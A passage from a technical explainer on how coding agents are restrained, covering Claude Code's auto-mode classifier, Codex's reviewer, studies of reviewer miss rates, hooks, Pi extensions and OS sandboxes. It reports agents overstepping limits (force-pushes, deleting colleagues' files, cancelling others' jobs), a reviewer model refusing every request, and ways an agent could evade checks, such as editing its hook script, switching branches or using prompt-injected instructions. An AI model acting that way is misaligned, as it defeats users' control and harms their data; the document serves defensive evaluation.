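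Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all Python programs, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the riskiest commands. The ignored rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic says its list of rules to ignore is inevitably incomplete.

The classifier works in two stages. The quick stage reads the conversation and the proposed action and outputs only a decision to allow or block, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the reasoning stage reads the same material, writes out its reasoning and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the quick stage, so the reasoning stage, which takes more time and compute, is rarely needed.

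Because the reasoning stage only reconsiders actions that the quick stage flagged, it can release an action but can't catch one that has already passed. It therefore reduces needless blocks at the price of more misses, as Anthropic's own tests confirm:

| What Anthropic tested | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, among 10,000 real calls by its staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
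| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts missed, among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour comes from this 17% miss rate. The rate was measured on only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't approved a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.

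#### What the reviewer can read

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes tool outputs, which is where injected instructions usually enter. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the upload.

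The classifier can see earlier tool calls, so if the agent puts a harmful command in a script and then runs the script, the classifier can find the command in the earlier edit. It can't do this if an allow rule covers the command that starts the script, because that call never reaches the classifier.

Without tool outputs, the classifier can lack facts it needs to judge an action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID by looking up the user's jobs or picked somebody else's job. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out tool outputs helps the classifier resist injection. In August 2026, it described additions that supply some missing facts, such as the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination of a `git push` is public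 or private.

When an action is blocked, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decisions to the user or, if there is no user interface, ends the process. Sub-agents get additional checks when the main agent assigns them a task and when they return their results, because a sub-agent would otherwise treat the main agent's instructions as the user's.

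Codex's automatic review covers a narrower set of actions. As of May 2026, approval prompts went to the user by default, but users could choose to send them to a reviewing agent instead. In the usual setup, commands that stay inside the sandbox don't need approval, so the reviewer judges only requests to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists actions the reviewer should block, including sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials and taking destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. OpenAI said Codex's Computer Use feature still asked the user for permission to use an app.

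Codex's reviewer reads a compact version of the conversation. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that in version 0.164.0 this included shortened tool outputs, and that the reviewer could run its own read-only queries. The reviewer can therefore look up, for example, who owns job `abc123`, but it may also read text that an attacker planted.

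Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. The lab ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded under automatic review and 19.03% in Full Access mode. The Claude result is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

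### Why the published miss rates differ so much

*Explicit authorization scope* reports far worse results than Anthropic's 17%. The researchers ran Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Qwen Code 0.26.1, an agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 372 cases each (1,116 runs). In 128 of the cases, the agent had to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or branches. The other 244 combined office tasks with prompt injections. The researchers recorded whether a reviewing model approved each action that reached it.

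| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures come from the 128 operations tasks. All the out-of-scope actions arose there, from ordinary requests with no attacker. The sample sizes differ because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. None of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, and Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of the authorised actions.

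Anthropic's 83% and the 54% to 93% are compatible because the two tests define a bad action differently. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Many such actions, like a force-push or the use of a stray credential, look risky in themselves.

In the three-product test, an action was out of scope if any of its targets lay outside the benchmark's permitted set. Deleting an old build file, for example, could be wrong if it belonged to a colleague rather than the user. The requests were deliberately unclear about such limits. A reviewer that can spot a dangerous command may have no way to tell that an ordinary one targets someone else's file.

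The 89% from Anthropic's tester experiment is for an even easier task, since every planted command was clearly dangerous. Someone choosing a product needs to know what kind of mistake each published catch rate covers before comparing them.

### Limits that nobody had stated

Nobody had stated the limit that applied to 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. To test whether this explained the misses, the researchers added one sentence stating the limit to each request and submitted the recorded actions to the reviewers again, without carrying them out. For a file clean-up, the sentence might permit the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user named alex and to the `auth` component, without listing those files.

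| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. The study's abstract gives these miss rates for the 132 actions with unstated limits, while its results table shows them as rates over all 143. The rates for the original requests differ from those in the live runs because the models don't always make the same decision twice.

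False blocks fell along with misses, although the change for Codex was just short of statistical significance. The reviewers had gained information that distinguished bad actions from good ones, whereas a stricter reviewer usually catches more bad actions by also blocking more good ones.

Stronger models didn't give the same benefit. When the researchers sent the original requests to a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so false blocks on the 224 authorised actions from the prompt injection tasks rose from 23 to 134.

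The researchers also had nine models judge the same actions using one procedure. The setting that best separated out-of-scope actions from authorised ones still missed 29% of the first group and blocked 30% of the second. Adding tool outputs to the original requests raised the average miss rate slightly, from 58% to 62%. A tool output can show that a file belongs to a colleague, but that doesn't help if nobody has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

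Tool outputs became useful once the request stated the limits. Adding the sentence that stated them reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and including tool outputs as well reduced it to 2%. The outputs helped most when the agent cancelled a job by its number. With the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic accepted this weakness when it hid tool outputs from its classifier, and that weakness accounted for one of Claude Code's two remaining misses.

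Most of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and it sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised because it didn't consider them high-risk. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

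#### The effect on the agent itself

When the added sentence stated the limits, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 complete reruns of the operations tasks. In the original runs, out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of the 128 tasks for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed for unrelated reasons.

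For a cooperative agent, a clear request may therefore prevent more mistakes than a better reviewer. Requests that named the target led to almost no out-of-scope actions even without the extra sentence, while a request covering a range of tickets led to them in 34% to 63% of cases, depending on the product.

These results show what complete and correct instructions can achieve. The researchers derived each sentence from the benchmark's answer key, which a developer doesn't have. They didn't test incomplete or wrong sentences, or attackers who adapt to the reviewer. Written limits are also still instructions to a model, so if the agent and the reviewer had both ignored them, nothing would have stopped a process from deleting the wrong file.

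The finding partly supports Wang and colleagues, who argue that people can't be removed from these decisions. One reason they give is that some information exists only in the user's head, so no model can work it out from the request. They also point out that in April 2026 none of the 21 products they studied let a model alone judge safety. Four months later, Claude Code made a reviewing model the default on several plans, so current practice now supports that part of the argument less well. The missing information is still a problem, but a user can supply it once, at the start of a task, instead of at each prompt.

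### Small models that check written rules

A reviewing model can be a *decision model*, which takes a description of an action and a list of questions and returns a probability for each question without writing any text. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests 22 of these models and two general language models as checkers of written rules. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building such a checker into its product.

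The test used 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules, 23 of which described hazards that a model could recognise from the call alone, such as permanent deletion or a force-push. It compared one-sentence definitions of the rules with versions that added examples of calls that should and shouldn't match. For example, a rule against deletion might match a command that empties a folder but not a dry run or a move to the trash.

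The examples raised hazard detection rates by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models available for the comparison, and reduced false alarms on 21. With the examples, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 98.2% of the hazards, up from 89.3% with the short definitions, and interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions, down from 77. A typical answer took 120 milliseconds, and a thousand requests cost 46 cents.

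Interruptions add up quickly because a false alarm on any rule interrupts a harmless action. If 23 rules each had a false-alarm rate of 2.5% and their errors were independent, about 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one false alarm. Jev's rate per rule with the short definitions was about 2.5%, but it interrupted 31% of harmless actions, presumably because its errors tended to fall on the same actions. Beno therefore recommends measuring interruptions per action instead of false alarms per rule.

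The strongest models did almost as well when Beno replaced the command and tool names in the examples with general descriptions. They evidently used the examples to learn where a rule's boundary lay and didn't need a list of commands to match, which is an advantage over the text patterns in an ordinary rule list.

The results probably overstate the benefit of longer rules. Language models wrote the test cases and labeled them according to the longer version of each rule, so some of the errors under the short version may be reasonable readings of a vague sentence. The checkers also depend on receiving the whole action. Ten models caught every hazard in very long actions when they received the full text, but only 65% when Beno cut off the actions after 16 KiB.

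In Beno's main test, the models judged each call without the user's request or any facts about the project. They could recognise a force-push, but they couldn't determine whether the user had asked for one, or whether a job the agent was trying to cancel belonged to somebody else.

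## Permission checks added by extensions

A checker like the ones Beno tested can block actions only after someone connects it to a harness. Claude Code lets users register their own checking programs alongside its built-in rules. Pi, a coding agent written by Mario Zechner, has no permission rules or prompts, so users who want them have to install or write an extension.

### Why Pi starts without checks

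Pi gives the model four tools by default, for reading, writing and editing files and running shell commands. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) describes Pi as "YOLO by default", meaning that the agent can change any file the user can change and run any command without asking for permission. He says he builds only what he needs, so he also left out a plan mode, sub-agents and MCP support.

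He objects to permission checks mainly because they can't prevent data theft. An agent that can read private data, run code and reach the network can send that data out in many ways, and blocking one leaves the others open. He therefore considers the checks in other coding agents "mostly security theater". Cutting off the network would stop the leak, but he thinks it would also make the agent mostly useless, and he expects attackers to find ways around a list of allowed domains. He also says that everybody already turns the prompts off to get work done. He advises users who are uncomfortable with this to run Pi in a container or choose another tool.

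Zechner is right that rules on command text don't confine a program, and Anthropic's approval figures support his low opinion of permission prompts. Other parts of his argument are weaker. Codex normally runs commands without network access and asks when a task needs it, so an agent can be useful without a permanent connection. His word "everybody" is also too strong, at least for Claude Code, where only a quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

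The bigger problem is that new Pi users start with no checks. By default, Pi shows no prompt before a recursive deletion, and there is no container unless the user sets one up. A mistaken deletion can happen without an attacker or a network connection, so the argument about data theft doesn't apply to it. Roy's records suggest that simple rules do catch such mistakes.

Pi lets users remove tools. When started with `pi --tools read,grep,find,ls`, the agent can explore a project but can't edit files or run commands. Zechner predicts that users won't be happy with this setup, and an agent that can't run tests is poorly suited to most repairs.

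For everything else, Pi relies on extensions. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Pi* that users can download extensions but usually have the agent write its own. One of his extensions intercepts calls to `pip` and `python` and redirects them to `uv`, another Python tool. Its purpose is to steer the agent towards the tool he prefers, but a security check can intercept calls in the same way.

### What a hook receives and returns

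Claude Code's hooks show the mechanism in more detail. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describe these steps for a `PreToolUse` hook, the type that checks a call before it runs:

1. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's *matcher*, such as `Bash` or `Edit|Write`. An optional `if` condition narrows this further with a permission pattern, such as `Bash(git *)`.
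2. If the call matches, Claude Code starts the hook and passes it the session's ID, the working directory, the tool's name and the tool's inputs. For `npm test`, the inputs include the text of the command. If a sub-agent made the call, the hook also receives that sub-agent's ID and type.
3. The hook does whatever its author programmed. It can look up the current git branch, query a company's web service or put the question to a language model.
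4. The hook returns a decision, or nothing. It can also return rewritten inputs, which Claude Code uses in place of the model's.

| What the hook returns | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Exit code 2, or "deny" | Refuses the call and normally gives the model the reason |
| "ask" | Prompts the user |
| "allow" | Skips the ordinary prompt, subject to the rules |
| Exit code 0 and no output | Continues with the usual permission checks |
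| Another exit code and no valid output | Normally continues as if the hook had not objected |

The last row matters for hooks used as safeguards, because if the hook's program crashes, Claude Code shows an error but usually lets the call go ahead. Setting the hook's `onFailure` field to `"block"` makes Claude Code block the call instead.

That setting doesn't catch every fault. Anthropic's sample script for protecting files extracts the path with `jq`, a program for reading JSON. If `jq` is missing, the path comes out empty and matches none of the protected patterns. The script then finishes with exit code 0, which Claude Code treats as no objection, so it allows the edit to continue. A hook that prints its decision in the wrong part of the JSON has a similar effect, because Claude Code ignores the misplaced field. The simplest way to find such errors is to ask the agent to do something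 the hook should forbid.

When several hooks match a call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and applies the strictest decision. A denial from one doesn't stop the others from finishing, so a logging hook will still record a command that another hook blocked. If two hooks change the same inputs, Anthropic doesn't guarantee which version the tool will receive.

OpenClaw, a personal agent built on Pi, has a similar check called `before_tool_call`, which can rewrite a call, block it or ask for approval. For some tools, such as the one that applies patches, OpenClaw also gives the check a list of the files the call is likely to touch. The list may include files the call doesn't touch and omit some that it does, so a check that relies on it can miss a file.

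### How hooks rank against rules

In Claude Code's six-step sequence, the deny and ask rules still apply after a hook returns "allow". Otherwise, a hook bundled with a project or plugin could override an administrator's denial. A hook's "allow" is therefore useful mainly for skipping prompts from the permission mode. It has no effect on file edits in plan mode.

A hook that denies a call stops it before Claude Code checks its permission rules, so an allow rule cannot override the denial. The denial also applies in `bypassPermissions` mode.

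In a deny-first system, a developer can also permit a dry run while refusing other pushes by allowing the whole shell tool and registering a hook that refuses any `git push` without `--dry-run`. Adding a deny rule for `git push` would block the dry run whatever the hook returned. The hook still checks only the command's text, so, like a deny rule, it can miss a push that a script runs.

A repository's settings can also turn off the safety hooks in a developer's personal settings, because a project's value for `disableAllHooks` overrides the user's. Deny rules can't be overridden this way, because the deny rules from different settings files all apply. Hooks in an administrator's managed settings keep running unless the administrator disables them too.

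#### Mods and the account they run under

A *mod* is a plugin whose JavaScript functions run inside the Claude Code process. It can answer a permission check after the ordinary hooks finish. What its approval can override depends on the machine and the login. According to Anthropic's permissions page, the stricter column below applies by default if the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

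| What would happen without the mod | Mod approves, organisation's settings or login | Mod approves, neither |
|---|---|---|
| A deny rule refuses the call | Still refused | Runs |
| A hook blocks the call | Still blocked | Runs |
| An ask rule or a hook raises a prompt | Still prompts | Runs without a prompt |
| The embedding program's callback decides | Callback still decides | Runs without the callback |

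The login has to be the credential that the session is using. Suppose a developer on a Team plan, whose laptop has no managed settings, starts a session with an API key instead. The looser column then applies, even if their Team login is still stored on the machine. A mod can then approve calls that the developer's deny rules refuse, although the rules file hasn't changed.

The effect of a mod's approval also depends on the permission mode. In plan mode, a mod can't approve file edits or other calls that make changes, under any account. In auto mode, a call that a mod approves usually skips the reviewing model. An individual developer who relies on a deny rule therefore has to know which mods they have installed, while a company can keep its denials in force through managed settings.

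### One protected directory

Suppose a developer wants the agent to repair tests without changing the code in `billing`. They adapt Anthropic's sample script so that it refuses any path containing `billing/`, and register it for the `Edit` and `Write` tools. The obvious alternative is a deny rule in the project's settings, `Edit(/billing/**)`. The two don't cover the same attempts:

| What the agent tries | Hook on `Edit` and `Write` | Deny rule |
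|---|---|---|
| Edit `billing/tax.ts` | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Change a notebook in `billing` with the notebook tool | Doesn't run | Blocks it |
| Change `billing/tax.ts` with a `sed` command that names it | Doesn't run | Blocks it |
| Edit `src/money/tax.ts`, where `src/money` is a link to `billing` | Finds no match | Blocks it |
| Edit `old-billing/tax.ts` | Blocks it by mistake | Doesn't match |
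| Run a test script that rewrites `billing/tax.ts` | Doesn't run | Doesn't match |

For an edit, the hook receives the path as the model wrote it. Claude Code resolves links when it applies its own rules, but the hook doesn't resolve `src/money` to `billing` unless its author adds code to do so. To cover the notebook tool, the author has to extend the matcher and also change the script, which reads `file_path`, because that tool puts the path in `notebook_path`. For fixed protection of one directory, the deny rule is shorter and covers more.

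The hook is worthwhile when the protection depends on something a rule can't express. For example, it could permit edits to `billing` only on branches whose names start with `billing-`. The developer then has to remove the deny rule, which would block those edits too, and extend the script by hand to cover the tools and links that the script misses. An agent with a shell can also switch branches itself, so the hook would help a team prevent accidental edits but would not stop an agent that switches branches to get around it.

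Neither method stops the test script. For people who need to know about every changed file, Anthropic suggests a second hook that scans the project each time the agent finishes responding. This would find the rewritten `tax.ts`, but only after the script had changed it. If the file is under version control, the developer can restore it.

The hook script also needs protection. In Anthropic's example it sits in the project's `.claude/hooks` folder, and in `bypassPermissions` mode Claude Code doesn't prompt before writes to `.claude`. The hook can still block actions in that mode, but the agent can edit the script. Adding `.claude/` to the script's protected paths prevents changes through the edit tools but not through shell commands.

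### Rebuilding rules as an add-on

Pi users can install the package *pi-permission-system* (masurii, 2026). Version 0.8.0, published in July, adds allow, ask and deny rules for tools, shell commands, MCP servers and skills. The package had about 3,200 downloads a month. The last matching rule decides, which is intended to let OpenCode users bring their policies with them. If no rule matches, a default for each category applies, and if the policy file is unreadable, the extension asks about everything.

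Before the agent starts, the extension removes denied tools from the model's list so that the model doesn't waste turns requesting them. It checks again each time the model calls a tool, and allows the call, refuses it or prompts the user. If a sub-agent can't display the prompt, the extension forwards it to the main session.

masurii's rules are safer than OpenCode's ordinary rules in two ways. First, a project's policy file can't loosen a denial in the user's global policy, whereas in OpenCode a later rule in the repository can. masurii's documentation doesn't describe the same protection for ask rules, so a denial is the safer choice for a user who wants a firm limit. Second, "Allow Always" lasts only until the session ends, so approvals don't accumulate across sessions.

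The package only partly covers tools that other extensions add. It checks every registered tool by name, and a rule for `*` can require approval for all of them. It also blocks calls to names that no extension has registered. But its path rules and its guard against leaving the working directory apply only to Pi's own file tools. If another extension adds a tool that uploads files, a user can deny the tool or require approval for each use, but can't use those path rules to allow uploads from one folder only.

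masurii compares shell patterns with the full command string. Claude Code splits a line into its separate commands, but masurii's documentation doesn't describe doing this, so users should test whether an allow pattern ending in a wildcard also covers a second command joined to the first.

The package has a "YOLO mode" that approves every ask without a prompt, and it provides a function that other extensions can use to turn this mode on. masurii gives a keyboard shortcut as an example. By default, the change is saved to the configuration file, so it outlasts the session. Denials still apply in this mode, but if a user's policy consists mainly of ask rules, an extension they installed for another purpose could disable nearly all of it.

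### Rules, a sandbox and a reviewer together

ptgamr, in *A Pi setup with permission, sandbox, and auto-review*, describes a way to combine three extensions on a developer's own machine. ptgamr had considered running Pi in a container, but the project used Docker to run its services. Giving a container control of the host's Docker would have handed it much of the power it was supposed to lose.

The first extension is `@gotgenes/pi-permission-system`, a different package from masurii's despite the similar name. It denies access to key files, `.env` files and anything outside the project, and it denies `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator. It allows all other shell commands, because the second extension, `@erichll/pi-sandbox`, runs them in an operating-system sandbox. The third, `@erichll/pi-auto-review`, uses a model to judge requests to leave the sandbox.

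An agent might try to run `docker compose ps`, which lists a project's services. The command can't work inside the sandbox because it has to contact Docker on the host. It matches a short list of commands that ptgamr made eligible for host access, so the reviewing model examines the full command. If the model approves, the command runs once outside the sandbox. `docker compose exec db bash`, which opens a shell in the database's container, isn't on the list, so it stays in the sandbox and fails. Approving a network request opens only that connection, and the command remains confined.

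If the reviewing model is unavailable, the question goes to the user. If the model refuses an action, the user can authorise one retry of that exact action, which the model reviews again. In either case, actions that the rules deny remain denied.

This division suits each part's strengths. The deny rules handle a few fixed prohibitions, the sandbox limits routine commands whatever their wording, and the model reviews only the exceptions. However, one eligible command, `docker compose up -d`, starts whatever services the project's Compose file defines, and the agent can normally edit that file. A reviewer that judges only the command could miss a change that gives a service access to the host's folders. None of the seven tests ptgamr lists for the setup has a script inside the project try to read `.env`.

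ptgamr says plainly that the setup "is not a proof of safety" and that an approved host command runs with the user's full rights.

### The price of added code

Users have to trust each of these extensions with their system before it can protect anything. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, notes that a plug-in gets full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. The marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or runtime sandboxing, and most developers install plug-ins without reading any source code. On the package page for masurii's extension, Pi similarly warns users to review the source first. The source is 645 kilobytes, plus one dependency, which is more than most people will read.

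Permission checks apply to tool calls that the model requests. A harmful extension can avoid them because its own code can open a file or a network connection without making a tool call. The precedence of mods in Claude Code therefore limits which of the agent's tool calls a mod can approve, but not what the mod's own code can do.

Isolation helps only if the extension runs inside it too. According to Pi's documentation, when Pi runs on the host but its built-in tools run in a virtual machine, tools from other extensions still run on the host unless their authors also redirect them. Running all of Pi in a container confines the extensions along with the agent.

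Extensions can come from a repository as well as from the user. According to masurii, Pi automatically discovers extensions in a project's `.pi/extensions` folder, so people should check that folder before starting Pi in a stranger's project.

Having the agent write a small extension, as Ronacher does, avoids relying on an unknown third party and produces code short enough to read. But the agent is then writing the check that will limit it, so someone has to read the code and test it with calls it should refuse.

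Added checks also need upkeep when the harness changes. A Claude Code hook written for `Bash` doesn't cover commands sent through the separate PowerShell tool, and a Windows user would see no error when the hook is skipped. Harness developers can update their built-in rules when they add a tool, but the author of a private hook has to notice the new tool and change the matcher.

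## How sandboxes, containers and virtual machines limit an agent

A hook written for `Bash` misses commands sent through PowerShell because it matches the tool's name. The operating system acts later, when a running program tries to open a file or make a connection. It allows or blocks the request based on which process made it and what that process may reach, regardless of the tool's name or the command's wording.

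### What the kernel checks

A program can read a disk or use a network card only through a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. For example, it calls `openat` to open a file or `connect` to reach another machine. The kernel checks each request against the limits attached to the process, then carries it out or returns an error.

A process passes its limits on to every process it starts. If `npm test` runs a script and the script starts a compiler, the same limits apply to all three. A sandbox can therefore block writes that neither a hook nor a rule could. If the developer who denied edits to `billing` also turns on Claude Code's sandbox, Claude Code adds the denied path to the sandbox's limits. When a test script then tries to rewrite `billing/tax.ts`, the kernel blocks the write.

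Linux has several mechanisms for limiting what a process can do. A *namespace* gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the files or the network. *Landlock* restricts the paths and ports a process may use, and *seccomp* blocks selected system calls. The macOS equivalent is *Seatbelt*, which checks a process's requests against a written profile.

### One command inside a sandbox

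Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on with `/sandbox`. Anthropic's sandboxing page, which covers releases up to 2.1.285, describes what happens to shell commands after that. On Linux, `npm test` goes through these steps:

1. The harness checks its permission rules. In the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode, most commands that will run inside the sandbox need no prompt.
2. The harness starts *bubblewrap*, a small program that creates namespaces and runs a command inside them.
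3. Inside the sandbox, the tests can read most of the disk but can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. They have no direct connection to the network.
4. If a test tries to write to the developer's home directory, the write fails, typically with the error "Read-only file system".

Zed also uses bubblewrap on Linux, and its announcement gives a minimal example, `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`. The option `--ro-bind / /` makes the whole disk visible inside the namespace but read-only. Without it the command would fail, because a new namespace contains no files and bubblewrap couldn't find `echo`. Further options make chosen directories writable. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex has compiled bubblewrap into its own program since mid-2026 and kept Landlock as a fallback.

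With Seatbelt, the harness runs the command through a system program called `sandbox-exec`, and the kernel checks each access against a profile rather than building a separate view of the disk. The profile also has to restrict access to system services that could start a program outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. Zed blocks the two main launching services on macOS, and Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages that let one application control another.

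The two systems also apply limits at different times. Seatbelt checks a path when a write happens, so it can protect a file that didn't exist when the command started. On Linux, Zed sets the limits once, when it creates the sandbox, and it warns that an agent with write access to an ordinary folder could create a `.git` directory there. Claude Code deals with this by putting empty, read-only placeholders where some protected files would go, then removing them when the command ends.

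### What the defaults allow

| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex, workspace-write mode | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, since version 1.14 |
| Reading | Nearly the whole machine | Allowed; a custom profile can deny paths | Most of the file system |
| Writing | Working directory, added directories, temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders | Open projects, temporary folder |
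| Read-only inside the project | Agent settings, Git hooks and configuration, some editor and shell files | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Git metadata |
| Network | Closed until someone approves a host | Closed | Closed until the user approves access |

All three products restrict writing much more than reading. A compiler or test runner needs libraries from all over the disk, so broad read access avoids many failures. It also means a sandboxed command can normally read a password file in the home directory. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so users have to name the ones they want to block.

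The read-only paths inside a project protect the developer after the session ends. A Git hook or an agent's settings file can start programs outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command that could edit these files could cause code to run outside it later. Claude Code makes only the hooks and configuration in `.git` read-only, so `git commit` works inside the sandbox. Codex and Zed make all of `.git` read-only, so a commit has to run outside. Zed keeps `.git` read-only for sandboxed commands even if the user approves writing everywhere else.

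#### Codex's three sandbox modes

Codex's sandbox has three common settings, according to OpenAI:

- In `read-only` mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In `workspace-write` mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace.
- In `danger-full-access` mode, it has no sandbox.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends starting with `workspace-write` in a version-controlled folder, where the user can undo bad edits, and with `read-only` in other folders.

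A user can set the approval policy to `never` in any of these modes. With `workspace-write`, the agent then works without prompts, but the kernel still blocks its commands from writing outside the workspace. Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode is less restrictive. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can retry a failed command outside it without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can connect to hosts the user never approved. Separate settings prevent both, but only if the user knows to change them.

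#### When the sandbox can't start

A missing package or an unsupported system can prevent a sandbox from starting. Claude Code then runs commands without one by default, but exits if the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. Zed may also run the command unprotected and put a warning in the output. Codex is stricter in its newer permission profiles, which OpenAI labels beta. On macOS it refuses to run a command whose limits it can't enforce, and on Linux and Windows it refuses policies that the available sandbox doesn't support.

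Windows users are the most likely to find that a sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, and Zed can sandbox commands only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). Codex has a native Windows sandbox, and its stronger version uses separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules.

A developer who relies on a sandbox should test it. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which the sandbox should block. Typing the file-creation command at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually doesn't test the sandbox, because commands the user types there normally run outside it.

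#### Leaving the sandbox

Some tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, including Docker and `watchman`, a file-watching program that the Jest test runner can use. When a command fails, Claude may request to run it again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether to allow it.

An allow rule written to avoid prompts can also let a command run outside the sandbox. If the developer has allowed `Bash(curl *)`, the rule also approves an unsandboxed retry of `curl`, so the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off the retry.

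Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after it added the sandbox to Claude Code. Fewer prompts should leave users with more attention for the ones that remain, but the figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### Network access through a proxy

Cutting off the network completely would prevent many ordinary tasks, such as installing a package. Claude Code therefore runs a *proxy* on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox, and sandboxed commands can connect only to this proxy. It forwards connections to approved hosts and blocks the rest.

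The command finds the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Programs that use those variables, including `npm` and `curl`, work once the user has approved the host. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the variables and try to connect directly, so they fail even when the host is approved, which can confuse a developer who has just added it.

When a command needs a new host in Manual mode, the user can approve the host for the session or permanently. In auto mode, as of version 2.1.271, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. An approved list applies only to that command. With `strictAllowlist` turned on, the proxy refuses every host that isn't on the allowlist without prompting the user.

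Codex blocks network access by default, and its proxy is a separate option. If a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can connect to any address. Turning on only the proxy has no effect, because the proxy restricts access but doesn't grant it.

Whoever controls an approved domain can also point it at an unexpected address, such as the developer's own machine or a service that gives cloud programs their credentials. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused approved names that resolve only to local addresses. Codex's proxy also blocks names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and recommends a lower-level network control for anyone who expects hostile name servers.

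### Making sure an approved path stays the same

A file path has a similar weakness, because the file or folder it points to can change. If a user approves writing to a folder and another program then replaces that folder with a link to somewhere else, a poorly designed sandbox could follow the link and allow writing there. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error, because the change happens after the program checks the path and before it uses it.

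The sandbox has to make its decision about the file or folder itself, rather than its path. Checking the path more quickly doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. On Linux, Zed resolves any links in the path, then opens the result. This gives Zed a handle that stays attached to the same file or folder even if someone later changes its name. If the path no longer leads to that file or folder when Zed sets up the sandbox, Zed doesn't run the command.

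Zed can't fully guarantee this for projects on a Windows drive that it reaches through WSL. The handle is attached to Linux's record of the file, and the Windows file behind that record could in principle change. Zed hasn't managed to exploit this in testing, but it found no documentation ruling it out, so the editor warns the user.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox in which a supervising process decides whether to allow some network connections. A program could change the destination address in its memory just after the supervisor reads it, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself.

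### Isolating the whole agent

Claude Code's file tools, hooks, mods and MCP servers run outside its command sandbox. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs, and recommends putting the entire Claude Code process inside an isolation boundary.

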